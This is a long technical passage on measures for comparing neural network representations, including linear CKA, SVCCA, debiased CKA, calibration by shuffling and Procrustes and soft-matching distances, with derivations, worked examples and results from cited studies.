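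Within these runs of layers, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. As its share approaches 1, linear CKA approaches the squared correlation between the first components of the two layers. The layers in a run had nearly the same first component, and removing it from the activations almost eliminated the pattern.

The results were reversed between networks trained from different seeds. Every large network had a block structure, but the layers in it were highly dissimilar to those in the block structure of a network trained from any other seed. Layers outside the block structure were more similar across seeds.

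The same three researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, later found the cause in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They examined where each test image lay along the first component. Most were near the middle, but a small group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed.

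This fits the calculation for inputs that move far away. The same images dominate layer after layer within one network, so the scores between its layers are close to 1, but different images dominate in networks trained from different seeds, so the scores between those networks are low. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block structure disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

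They also tested whether the background colour itself was responsible, by filling whole images with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the network that responded to blue, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The other network showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on tissue scans, the dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

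The layers in the block structure did add little for the task, so the high scores between them were not purely measurement error. In the 2020 experiments, linear classifiers trained on successive layers improved very little inside the block, and deleting some of its layers hardly reduced the network's accuracy. But the high scores came from a minority of the images, and without those images the scores between the same layers were no longer uniformly high. The low scores between networks trained from different seeds are more misleading, since they mainly reflect which background colour each network happened to respond to.

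Networks can perform well without these dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component of a layer accounted for more than 20% of the layer's variance. This removed the block structure without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and on small training sets. Randomly changing the colours of training images also weakened the block structure. Nguyen and colleagues cautioned that such changes to training can affect accuracy in other ways, so the gains don't prove that the block structure was harmful.

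Davari and colleagues removed the block structure in a different way, by training three wide residual networks to match the CKA map of a narrow one. The wide networks' accuracies were 93.7% to 93.9% before this training and 93.2% to 94.1% after it.

### Recurrent networks that solve a task in the same way

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that both SVCCA and CKA separated networks by architecture, although the networks had largely found the same solution. They studied recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step. They combined four architectures with two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 seeds, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

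In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, −1 or 1, on each of three input channels, so it had to store one of eight combinations. In a plot that placed networks closer together when their SVCCA distance was smaller, the networks clustered by design and nonlinear function. CKA grouped them in much the same way.

They then compared how the networks worked over time by finding their fixed points, which are states that change little or not at all while the input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. It also had unstable fixed points, which directed the state towards one corner or another when an input changed.

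To compare these structures, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. They turned the results into a table of transition probabilities, which ignores the exact positions of the fixed points and the paths between them. By this measure, all the designs had very similar solutions.

In some tasks, the networks agreed only partly. When they had to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, all of them oscillated around one fixed point for each frequency. When they had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, they all stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points. But the arrangement of those points differed between tanh and ReLU networks, and some designs spread the total over more directions than others.

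In the adding task, SVCCA also rated a trained and an untrained network as more similar than two trained ones. A trained tanh network correlated more strongly with both an untrained tanh network and an untrained ReLU network than with a trained ReLU network. The score therefore depended more on the nonlinear function than on whether the network could do the task.

SVCCA correctly showed that activations differed between designs by more than a linear transformation, but that difference is not evidence that the networks use different methods. Two networks can have the same transitions between states even if a nonlinear map relates their activations, so neither ignoring rotations nor ignoring all invertible linear transformations would solve the problem. The comparison of fixed points is coarse, though, and some of the agreement it finds comes from the task itself, because any network that solves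 the memory task needs eight distinguishable states. The comparison also works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the exceptions, which were fewer than 10% of the networks in the memory task.

### Copies of the same feature

Duplicated neurons can lower linear CKA to zero between networks that compute the same function. Yamins and Nayebi proved this with two layers that both contain two features, u₁ and u₂. One layer has M copies of u₁ and one of u₂, and the other has one copy of u₁ and M of u₂. In each network, the next layer gives each of the M copies 1/M of the feature's original weight, so both networks produce the same outputs.

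Each copy adds another term to the Gram matrix. The matrices are Mu₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ and u₁u₁ᵀ + Mu₂u₂ᵀ. Their inner product is 2M, and the length of each is √(M² + 1), so

CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

| Copies, M | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 |

A ReLU network can produce the same scores without duplicate neurons. Multiplying a neuron's activations by √M has the same effect on the Gram matrix as replacing the neuron with M copies, and the next layer can undo the scaling.

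A similar problem arises in comparisons with brains, where electrodes record only some of the neurons. If nearby neurons respond to similar things, an electrode array in one place records many near-copies of a few features and misses others. Yamins and Nayebi consider a layer made of K patches whose patterns of similarity are equally strong and unrelated to one another. Comparing the whole layer with a recording from one patch gives a score of 1/√K, or 0.25 for 16 patches, even though the recording comes from the same layer.

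Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct feature once, scaled to length 1, before computing CKA. This corrected score is 1 if two networks match exactly up to a linear map both before and after a nonlinear step, and certain conditions on redundancy hold. However, the correction makes a faint feature count as much as a strong one, which is the property of CCA that linear CKA was meant to avoid. Yamins and Nayebi also describe a version that weights each feature by how strongly the next layer uses it, relative to the resources needed to produce it. In trained networks, neurons are more often similar than identical, so either version requires deciding when two neurons represent the same feature.

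### Distances in the same order

Linear CKA can also be low between two layers that agree completely on which inputs are closer together than others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, start with a layer in which every input's activations have length 1. They replace each dot product k between two inputs with exp(β(k − 1)), where β is positive. A squared distance d then becomes

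2 − 2exp(−βd/2).

This increases with d, so the ranking of distances stays the same and every input keeps its nearest neighbours. But large distances become almost equal. With β = 10, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00.

As β grows, the distances between different inputs all approach the same value, and the new table of dot products approaches the identity matrix. Linear CKA with the original layer then approaches √(P/(n − 1)), where P is the original layer's participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. If P is 9 and n is 10,000, this limit is 0.03. A rank-based version of representational similarity analysis would still give a perfect score.

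However, the new layer needs at least n − 1 independent neurons because its table of dot products has full rank, so a layer with 768 neurons can't reproduce this example exactly for 10,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues also point to earlier uniqueness results that rule out such an extreme disagreement when both representations have the same low number of dimensions and the inputs are dense.

The training objective can produce a less extreme version. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to matching inputs, such as an image and its caption, and different activations to other inputs. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a finite set of inputs and two learners, each using a different common contrastive objective. As the training data grow, both learners recover the same order of distances, but the formula above relates one learner's distances to the other's,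 where 1/β is the temperature, a setting in one of the objectives. The learners agree on every nearest neighbour, but the CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they have.

### Whether training produces such changes

Real training may not produce these examples. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations they identify don't necessarily occur in many applications, and they write that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA in general.

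The reply is strongest for rescaled and duplicated neurons, because the usual penalty on large weights discourages the versions that change the score. For example, a ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, has a total squared weight of 2. Replacing it with ten copies that each keep the incoming weight of 1 and have an outgoing weight of 0.1 raises the total to 10.1. The total for ten copies is smallest when each copy has both original weights divided by √10. It is then still 2, and the ten copies together add exactly as much to the Gram matrix as the original neuron did, so linear CKA doesn't change. This agrees with Theiss and colleagues' result for smallest-weight networks.

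Shi and colleagues reached a similar result for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one weight matrix and reconstructs it with another. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the imbalance between the two matrices stays constant during training. The random starting weights therefore determine how the hidden layer stretches each direction, and more data can't remove the difference between two runs.

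For example, suppose the data have two directions of equal variance. If the imbalance is 3 in the first direction and −3 in the second, the hidden layer gives the first about 11 times as much variance as the second. A run with the opposite imbalances does the reverse, and the CKA between the two runs is 0.18. With a penalty on large weights, all the best solutions for one set of training data have the same stretch. But when Shi and colleagues tested networks that didn't meet the assumptions of their theorems, the results contradicted several of their predictions, so this explanation may not hold for larger models.

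The reply is weaker for outlying inputs, because the block structure arose in ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The evidence for this structure comes mainly from image networks that were large for their training sets, and Nguyen and colleagues left open whether language models trained on much larger and more varied data behave the same way. The differences between recurrent networks also arose in ordinary training with a weight penalty.

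Users of linear CKA can check for dominant inputs by measuring how much of each layer's variance the first principal component explains. If it explains most of the variance, they can find the inputs with the largest values along it and recompute the score without them. Davari and colleagues consider caution especially important when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for downloaded models.

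## How width, number of inputs and choice of inputs move the scores

SVCCA and linear CKA scores both depend on the number of neurons in a layer and on the number and choice of inputs. This matters most when comparing different architectures, whose layers usually differ in width.

### Scores for unrelated layers

Two unrelated layers filled with random numbers still get nonzero scores from both methods. Suppose X has p₁ neurons and Y has p₂, with p₂ ≥ p₁. Both layers receive n inputs, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

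Centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the columns of Y span p₂ of them. On average, a random direction has a share p₂/(n − 1) of its squared length in those p₂ dimensions, because no dimension is favoured. The mean squared canonical correlation is the average of this share over the directions of X, so its expected value is

p₂/(n − 1).

The score doesn't depend on the width of the narrower layer. If p₂ is at least n − 1, the score is 1, so CCA can't distinguish any two layers that wide.

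For linear CKA, we need the sizes of YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY. If each activation has variance 1, each of the p₁p₂ entries of YᵀX has an expected square of n − 1. The table XᵀX has p₁ diagonal entries, with an expected square of (n − 1)(n + 1), and p₁(p₁ − 1) other entries, with an expected square of n − 1. Adding these up gives

‖YᵀX‖² ≈ p₁p₂(n − 1) and ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ p₁(n − 1)(n + p₁).

Substituting them into the formula for linear CKA gives approximately

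√(p₁p₂/((n + p₁)(n + p₂))).

| Widths | Inputs | CCA, mean squared correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 512 and 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 512 and 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 512 and 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

So even with 10,000 inputs, a layer of 512 neurons looks more similar to an unrelated layer of 4,096 neurons than to an unrelated layer of its own width. For SVCCA, use of the formula requires replacing the width with the number of directions kept after truncation. The chance level for SVCCA is also somewhat higher than the formula gives, because SVCCA usually averages the correlations rather than their squares.

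### Chance levels in real layers

Real layers don't spread their variance evenly, and this lowers the chance level of linear CKA a great deal. To find it for two given layers, we can shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that its inputs no longer correspond to those of the other. Averaged over all possible orders, the inner product of two centred Gram matrices K and L is exactly

tr(K) tr(L)/(n − 1).

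Dividing by the lengths of K and L gives the average linear CKA after shuffling,

√(P₁P₂)/(n − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the layers' participation ratios, their effective numbers of directions.

Linear CKA is much less prone to chance similarity when a few directions dominate. The layer in the earlier example, with 768 neurons and eigenvalues falling from 1 to 1/768, has a participation ratio of only 32. With 1,000 inputs, the chance level of linear CKA between two such layers is 0.03, compared with 0.43 for random matrices of the same width. The mean squared canonical correlation is still 0.77 by chance, and truncating at 99% of the variance only lowers it to 0.72, because 715 directions remain.

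Noise can also raise the score under this formula, because noise of equal strength in every direction spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the participation ratio. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this effect when comparing representations averaged over a text's tokens, and therefore uses a corrected version of CKA.

### Correcting for the number of inputs

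The chance similarity comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive and their products always add to the score. The other products can be positive or negative, and they tend to cancel when the layers are unrelated.

Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC, the unnormalised form of CKA, that leaves out these self-comparisons. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The estimate is

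[tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)]/(n(n − 3)),

where 1 is a column of ones. The first term adds up the products for all pairs of different inputs. The other two replace the usual centring, which would bring the self-comparisons back in. If the inputs are a random sample, the expected value of this estimate is the HSIC for the whole population, however small the sample (it needs at least four inputs). Kornblith and colleagues added a version of CKA based on it, called debiased CKA, to a later version of their 2019 paper.

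When every input's activations have the same length, the correction amounts to subtracting the inner product's average over all shuffles from the inner product itself. The example layers X and Z meet this condition and share only the faint direction. Their uncorrected linear CKA is 0.0001, but the average after shuffling the four pictures is 0.34, so they are less similar than chance. Debiased CKA, unlike the usual version, can be negative, and for these layers it is −0.51.

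Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on random numbers and brain recordings in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. By the formula above, the uncorrected score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 across this range. The measured score did rise steeply, while the debiased score stayed near zero.

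They then repeated a common comparison between brains and image networks. The recordings were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of three people looking at 720 images, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of magnetic fields at the scalp for 1,854 images. For fMRI, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher with the images in the right order than with the recordings shuffled, and for MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data and zero for the real MEG data. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

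Shuffled brain recordings and random numbers get different uncorrected CKA scores. The shuffling formula shows that the shuffled score depends only on the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variance is spread over. Shuffling doesn't change this ratio, and random numbers have a higher one. This is a simpler explanation than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that uncorrected CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data.

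### Measuring only some of the neurons

Unrelated layers look similar when they are compared on too few inputs. Measuring too few neurons can be a problem too, because it makes similar layers look different, but this mainly concerns neuroscience, where electrodes record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area.

Debiased CKA doesn't solve this problem. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that if we record q₁ and q₂ neurons from two populations, the debiased score is approximately the true CKA divided by

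√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. In one of their simulations, both populations had the same representation, with 300 equally strong directions. With 200 neurons from each, the formula gives a score of 0.40, although the true value is 1.

The cause is again self-comparison, this time of neurons. CKA's denominator compares each layer with itself, so it includes the product of every recorded neuron with itself, which makes it too large. The numerator compares neurons from different populations and has no such terms. Chun and colleagues proposed an estimator that leaves out these products as well.

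They tested it on recordings from two monkeys by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area, for which the true score should be close to 1. The usual estimates were far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, while theirs was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late one. Image networks also matched IT less well than V1, so relative to the match between monkeys, they were about equally close to all three areas.

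Chun and colleagues also objected to the conclusion Murphy and colleagues drew from random data. Debiased CKA is zero for unrelated tables of any width, but that doesn't show that it no longer depends on the number of neurons, because a true score of zero divided by any factor is still zero. The dependence appears only when the representations really are similar.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found that sampling few neurons can also change which of two models appears closer to a brain. With few neurons, the large principal components of the sample point roughly in the right directions, but the small ones become mixtures of many components. In a simulation, one model shared the brain's first three components and a second shared the next three. They compared each model with the brain using a truncated CCA that kept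 ten components from each side. The second model had the higher true score, but the first scored higher with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons. They also developed a method for estimating the true score, but it assumes that the eigenvalues of the full population follow a power law.

In artificial networks we can record every neuron, so there is no sampling problem if the question is about that particular layer. But sampling might partly explain why Morcos and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar across seeds. Suppose each network's neurons were independent draws from the same infinitely wide layer, with a participation ratio of 20. Chun and colleagues' formula would then give a score of 0.77 at a width of 64 and 0.98 at a width of 1,024, even though the underlying representation is the same. Neurons that train together are not independent draws, so sampling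 is at most part of the explanation.

### CKA has no unbiased estimator

Despite its name, debiased CKA is still biased. It divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and such a ratio is not generally unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in all cases if we observe only a limited number of neurons.

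Their proof uses two unrelated response patterns of equal strength. Every neuron in the first population has pattern 1. Each neuron in the second has pattern 1 with probability p and pattern 2 otherwise. The true CKA between the populations is

p/√(2p² − 2p + 1).

If we record N neurons from the second population, our only information about p is the number of them that have pattern 1. This number follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimate can have an expected value equal to the true CKA over a whole range of p. For example, with p = 0.5 and one recorded neuron, the usual CKA is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5, while the true value is 0.71.

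Larger samples don't necessarily remove the bias either. Xiong and colleagues consider two samples of neurons from the same population, in which the activations for different inputs are unrelated. If each sample always has as many neurons as there are inputs, uncorrected CKA approaches 0.5 instead of 1 as both numbers grow.

The related quantity they study, the centred kernel distance, is the distance between the two centred Gram matrices instead of the angle. Its square is

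HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y),

with each Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons. All three terms have unbiased estimators, and adding and subtracting unbiased estimates leaves the result unbiased. Xiong and colleagues also proved a bound on the variance of the estimate that shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. Because the bound depends on both numbers, adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stops helping. They recommend keeping the two roughly equal.

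However, unlike CKA, the distance changes under isotropic scaling. A layer and a copy with doubled activations have a CKA of 1, but their squared distance is nine times the layer's HSIC with itself. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity to scale may be undesirable and don't recommend the distance over other measures in general.

### Calibration and the claim that large models converge

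In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size. But larger models are usually also wider and deeper, and greater width and depth can both raise the scores even if the representations don't converge.

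Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. That score tends to be higher for deeper models by chance alone, because it is picked from more pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling. Their procedure works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

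1. Compute the score for the real data.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the score again. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, take the highest here too.
3. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times.
4. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, so that unrelated models exceed it at most 5% of the time.
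5. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1.

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, calibration lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.29. In a test on random layers, the highest uncorrected CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated score stayed the same. The highest score still rose when each pair of layers was calibrated separately before the maximum was taken.

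They then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues on 1,024 images with matching texts, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance similarity could be large. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
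| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

SVCCA also lost its upward trend. The last measure in the table is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width, so there was little to correct.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares distances between close neighbours, also showed no alignment after calibration. The hypothesis fits the result of Shi and colleagues that two training objectives can produce the same order of distances while CKA stays below 1.

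I find this convincing as a criticism of the earlier CKA evidence, but it doesn't rule out convergence in distances. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still positive, and the language models date from 2022 and 2023. Xiong and colleagues also point out that setting the zero point empirically doesn't correct the bias from sampling few inputs or neurons when the representations really are similar. Calibration mainly shows whether a score is higher than we would expect from unrelated models.

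### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two untrained networks can score far above chance because even random early layers preserve much of the similarity between inputs. Shuffling the inputs to one network breaks the resulting match between the two, so calibrating against shuffled data leaves this match in the score as a real relationship.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18 networks, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to all the weights of a trained one. Linear CKA was 0.99 between these two networks, but only 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

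To correct for this, they computed a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtracted a multiple of it from each layer's Gram matrix, choosing the multiple that left the smallest remainder. They then removed any negative eigenvalues from the remainders and computed CKA on the results. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and to 0.72 for the trained pair. Rotating a representation or scaling it isotropically still doesn't change the corrected score.

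Apart from the step that removes negative eigenvalues, this is a partial correlation. If c is the cosine between the two layers' Gram matrices, and a and b are their cosines with K₀, the corrected score is

(c − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If all three cosines are 0.99, the corrected score is 0.50. The correction therefore magnifies small differences when both layers are similar to the inputs, which helps to tell networks apart but also makes the score sensitive to noise.

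In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether the scores could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. One network in each trained pair had learned ImageNet and the other CIFAR-10. In the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected score distinguished all 50 pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, neither score distinguished more than 4%. The researchers suggest that the deeper representations do differ, because the two datasets contain different classes, but also that the inputs' influence may no longer be a simple added term at that depth.

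The correction also helped with language models fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. The more a language differs from English, the more we expect fine-tuning to change the model. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the model's similarity to itself before fine-tuning was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for the corrected score. For predicting accuracy on corrupted images, the improvement was tiny, from 0.139 to 0.145.

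Whether to remove the inputs' influence depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. Two random networks that preserve the similarities between images have similar representations, so a score of 0.99 describes them correctly. The score is misleading only when used as evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

### Different inputs, different rankings

Even with enough inputs, the result for one dataset may not hold for another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then tested whether pairs that were more similar than others on one dataset were also more similar on the rest. This consistency depended mainly on the training objective and little on architecture or model size. It was highest for models trained without labels and lower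 for models trained to classify images or to match images with text.

Model pairs with very high or very low average scores varied least between datasets, and those in the middle varied most. Models with similar representations tended to perform similarly on datasets that covered a single domain, but this relationship was consistently weak on specialised datasets, such as medical images. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet, so more images of the same kind would not have removed these differences.

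Narrowing the inputs to a single class can change the score greatly. Suppose two layers share a direction that separates dogs from cats, with an eigenvalue of 100 in each layer. Each layer also has ten directions with eigenvalues of 1, which vary within the classes and are unrelated to those in the other layer. On all the images, linear CKA is 10,000/10,010, or 0.999. If we use only dogs, the value along the shared direction is constant, so centring removes it and the score falls to about its chance level. Kornblith and colleagues did not find such a drop within CIFAR-10 classes, but it could still happen with other networks or with narrower classes, such as a single breed of dog.

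A very regular set of inputs can also hide a relationship. Suppose we photograph an object from evenly spaced angles θ around a full circle. One layer has the activations cos θ and sin θ, and another has cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ. Either layer determines the angle exactly. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full circle, so both CCA and linear CKA are 0. If we use only angles within 15 degrees of θ = 0, all the sine activations are nearly proportional to θ, and linear CKA is above 0.99. Both results are correct for their inputs, because no linear map relates the layers over the full circle, but one nearly does over the narrow range.

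## Measures that ignore other transformations

The invariances of SVCCA and linear CKA follow from their formulas. In 2021, Williams and colleagues instead chose which transformations to ignore first, then derived a distance that ignores them.

### From a group of transformations to a distance

Call the chosen set of transformations G. The distance is whatever remains between two layers after the best alignment that G allows:

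d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G.

The distance d is 0 if some member of G turns Y into X. Williams and colleagues proved that d is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality if G meets two conditions. First, G must be a group, which means that it contains the identity, the inverse of every member and the composition of any two members. Second, every member must preserve distances, which limits G to orthogonal transformations.

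The proof uses both conditions. For any three layers X, Y and Z, let S be the best alignment of Y with X, and T the best alignment of Z with Y. Then

‖X − ZTS‖ ≤ ‖X − YS‖ + ‖YS − ZTS‖ = ‖X − YS‖ + ‖Y − ZT‖.

The last step works because S preserves distances. TS also belongs to G, so the best alignment of Z with X is at least as good as TS, and therefore d(X, Z) is at most d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z). The distance is symmetric because every T in G has an inverse in G, and ‖X − YT‖ = ‖XT⁻¹ − Y‖.

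If G contains every orthogonal transformation, d is the orthogonal Procrustes distance. To calculate it, expand the square:

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, so the trace equals tr(S VᵀQU). The matrix VᵀQU is orthogonal and has no entry above 1, so the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values in S. Choosing Q = VUᵀ reaches that maximum. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, ‖·‖∗, and therefore

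d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Khosla and Williams point out that this formula also works for layers of different widths. If we first scale both layers to length 1, the nuclear norm becomes the score that Cloos and colleagues call normalised Bures similarity:

Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

For the example layers X and Y, the singular values of XᵀY are 100 and 0, and both layers have length √101, so the score is 100/101, or 0.99. For X and Z, the score is 1/101, or 0.01. For X and W, both singular values are 100, and the score is 200/1,010, or 0.20.

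Linear CKA ranks the three pairs in the same order, but its values (0.9999, 0.0001 and 0.02) are more extreme. This is because linear CKA weights a shared direction by its variance in each layer, while Procrustes similarity weights it by its standard deviation. CCA gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same pairs.

Scaling the layers to length 1 also changes whether Z or W is closer to X. The unscaled Procrustes distance from X is 1.4 for Y, 14.1 for Z and 99 for W. After scaling, W is closer than Z, because its angle from X is 79 degrees and Z's is 89.

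The arccosine of Procrustes similarity is also a true distance, but 1 minus the similarity is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues measured how often it does so when comparing 48 regions of the mouse brain and, separately, 2,000 image networks from a public collection. They found violations for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions and 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks. The choice between the two measures also changed how the brain regions clustered.

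The angle made it possible to represent each network as a point in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions with little distortion. A network's position in that space predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even when the position was based only on the first layer, which had the same design in every network.

### Between rotations and all linear transformations

Most invertible linear transformations don't preserve distances, so G can't contain them all. Williams and colleagues instead whiten the layers partly or fully before looking for the best rotation. They replace X with

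X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)),

where α is between 0 and 1. This turns each singular value s of X into αs + 1 − α. With α = 1 the layer doesn't change, and the score is Procrustes similarity. With α = 0 every direction has the same strength, and for layers of equal width the score is the mean canonical correlation.

| α | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
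| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Klabunde and colleagues list this score as invariant to isotropic scaling only at the two ends of α's range. At α = 0.1, multiplying all the activations in X and Y by 10 raises the score from 0.78 to 0.97. Anyone using an intermediate α therefore has to bring the layers to a common scale before comparing them.

A measure that ignores more transformations also needs more inputs, because a more flexible alignment can fit more chance patterns. In Williams and colleagues' tests on convolutional networks, the version that ignores all linear transformations needed more inputs to reach a stable value than those that ignore only rotations or reorderings.

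Williams and colleagues also derived a distance for convolutional layers that lets the channels rotate but allows only shifts of the whole image across positions. The best shifts were usually close to zero, so they mostly left shifts out. Without shifts, the distance is the Procrustes distance on a table that treats each position as another input.

### Matching single neurons

Testing whether the same neurons recur in another network requires a stricter measure than Procrustes. If G contains only reorderings of neurons, the measure is the one-to-one matching distance. A layer of 512 neurons has too many orderings to try them all, but a standard algorithm finds the best one in time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. The matching distance between X and a copy rotated by 45 degrees is 7.7, while the Procrustes distance is 0.

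One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with soft matching, which treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each of the p₁ neurons in the first layer holds 1/p₁ of a material, and each of the p₂ neurons in the second must receive 1/p₂ of it. For each pair of neurons, the amount moved is multiplied by the squared distance between their columns of activations, and the soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible sum of these products. With equal widths, some one-to-one matching always achieves this minimum, so the measure agrees with the one-to-one matching distance up to a constant factor.

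Matching each neuron with its best partner, even if several neurons share the same one, would be simpler, but it would make a wide layer look similar to almost everything. Suppose one layer has the single neuron u₁, another has u₂, and a third has both. The first two layers have nothing in common, yet each would match the third perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with the third layer, because half of the single neuron's weight must be matched to an unrelated neuron.

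That score comes from a second version of soft matching, which scales each centred neuron to length 1 and maximises the average correlation between matched neurons. This version ignores reordering and positive rescaling of individual neurons, the exact linear symmetries of a ReLU layer. The last column of the table compares X with its rotated copy.

| Measure | Linear transformations it ignores | Y | Z | W | X rotated |
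|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching, as a cosine | reordering, isotropic scaling | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Soft matching, correlation | reordering, positive scaling of single neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes similarity | orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1 |
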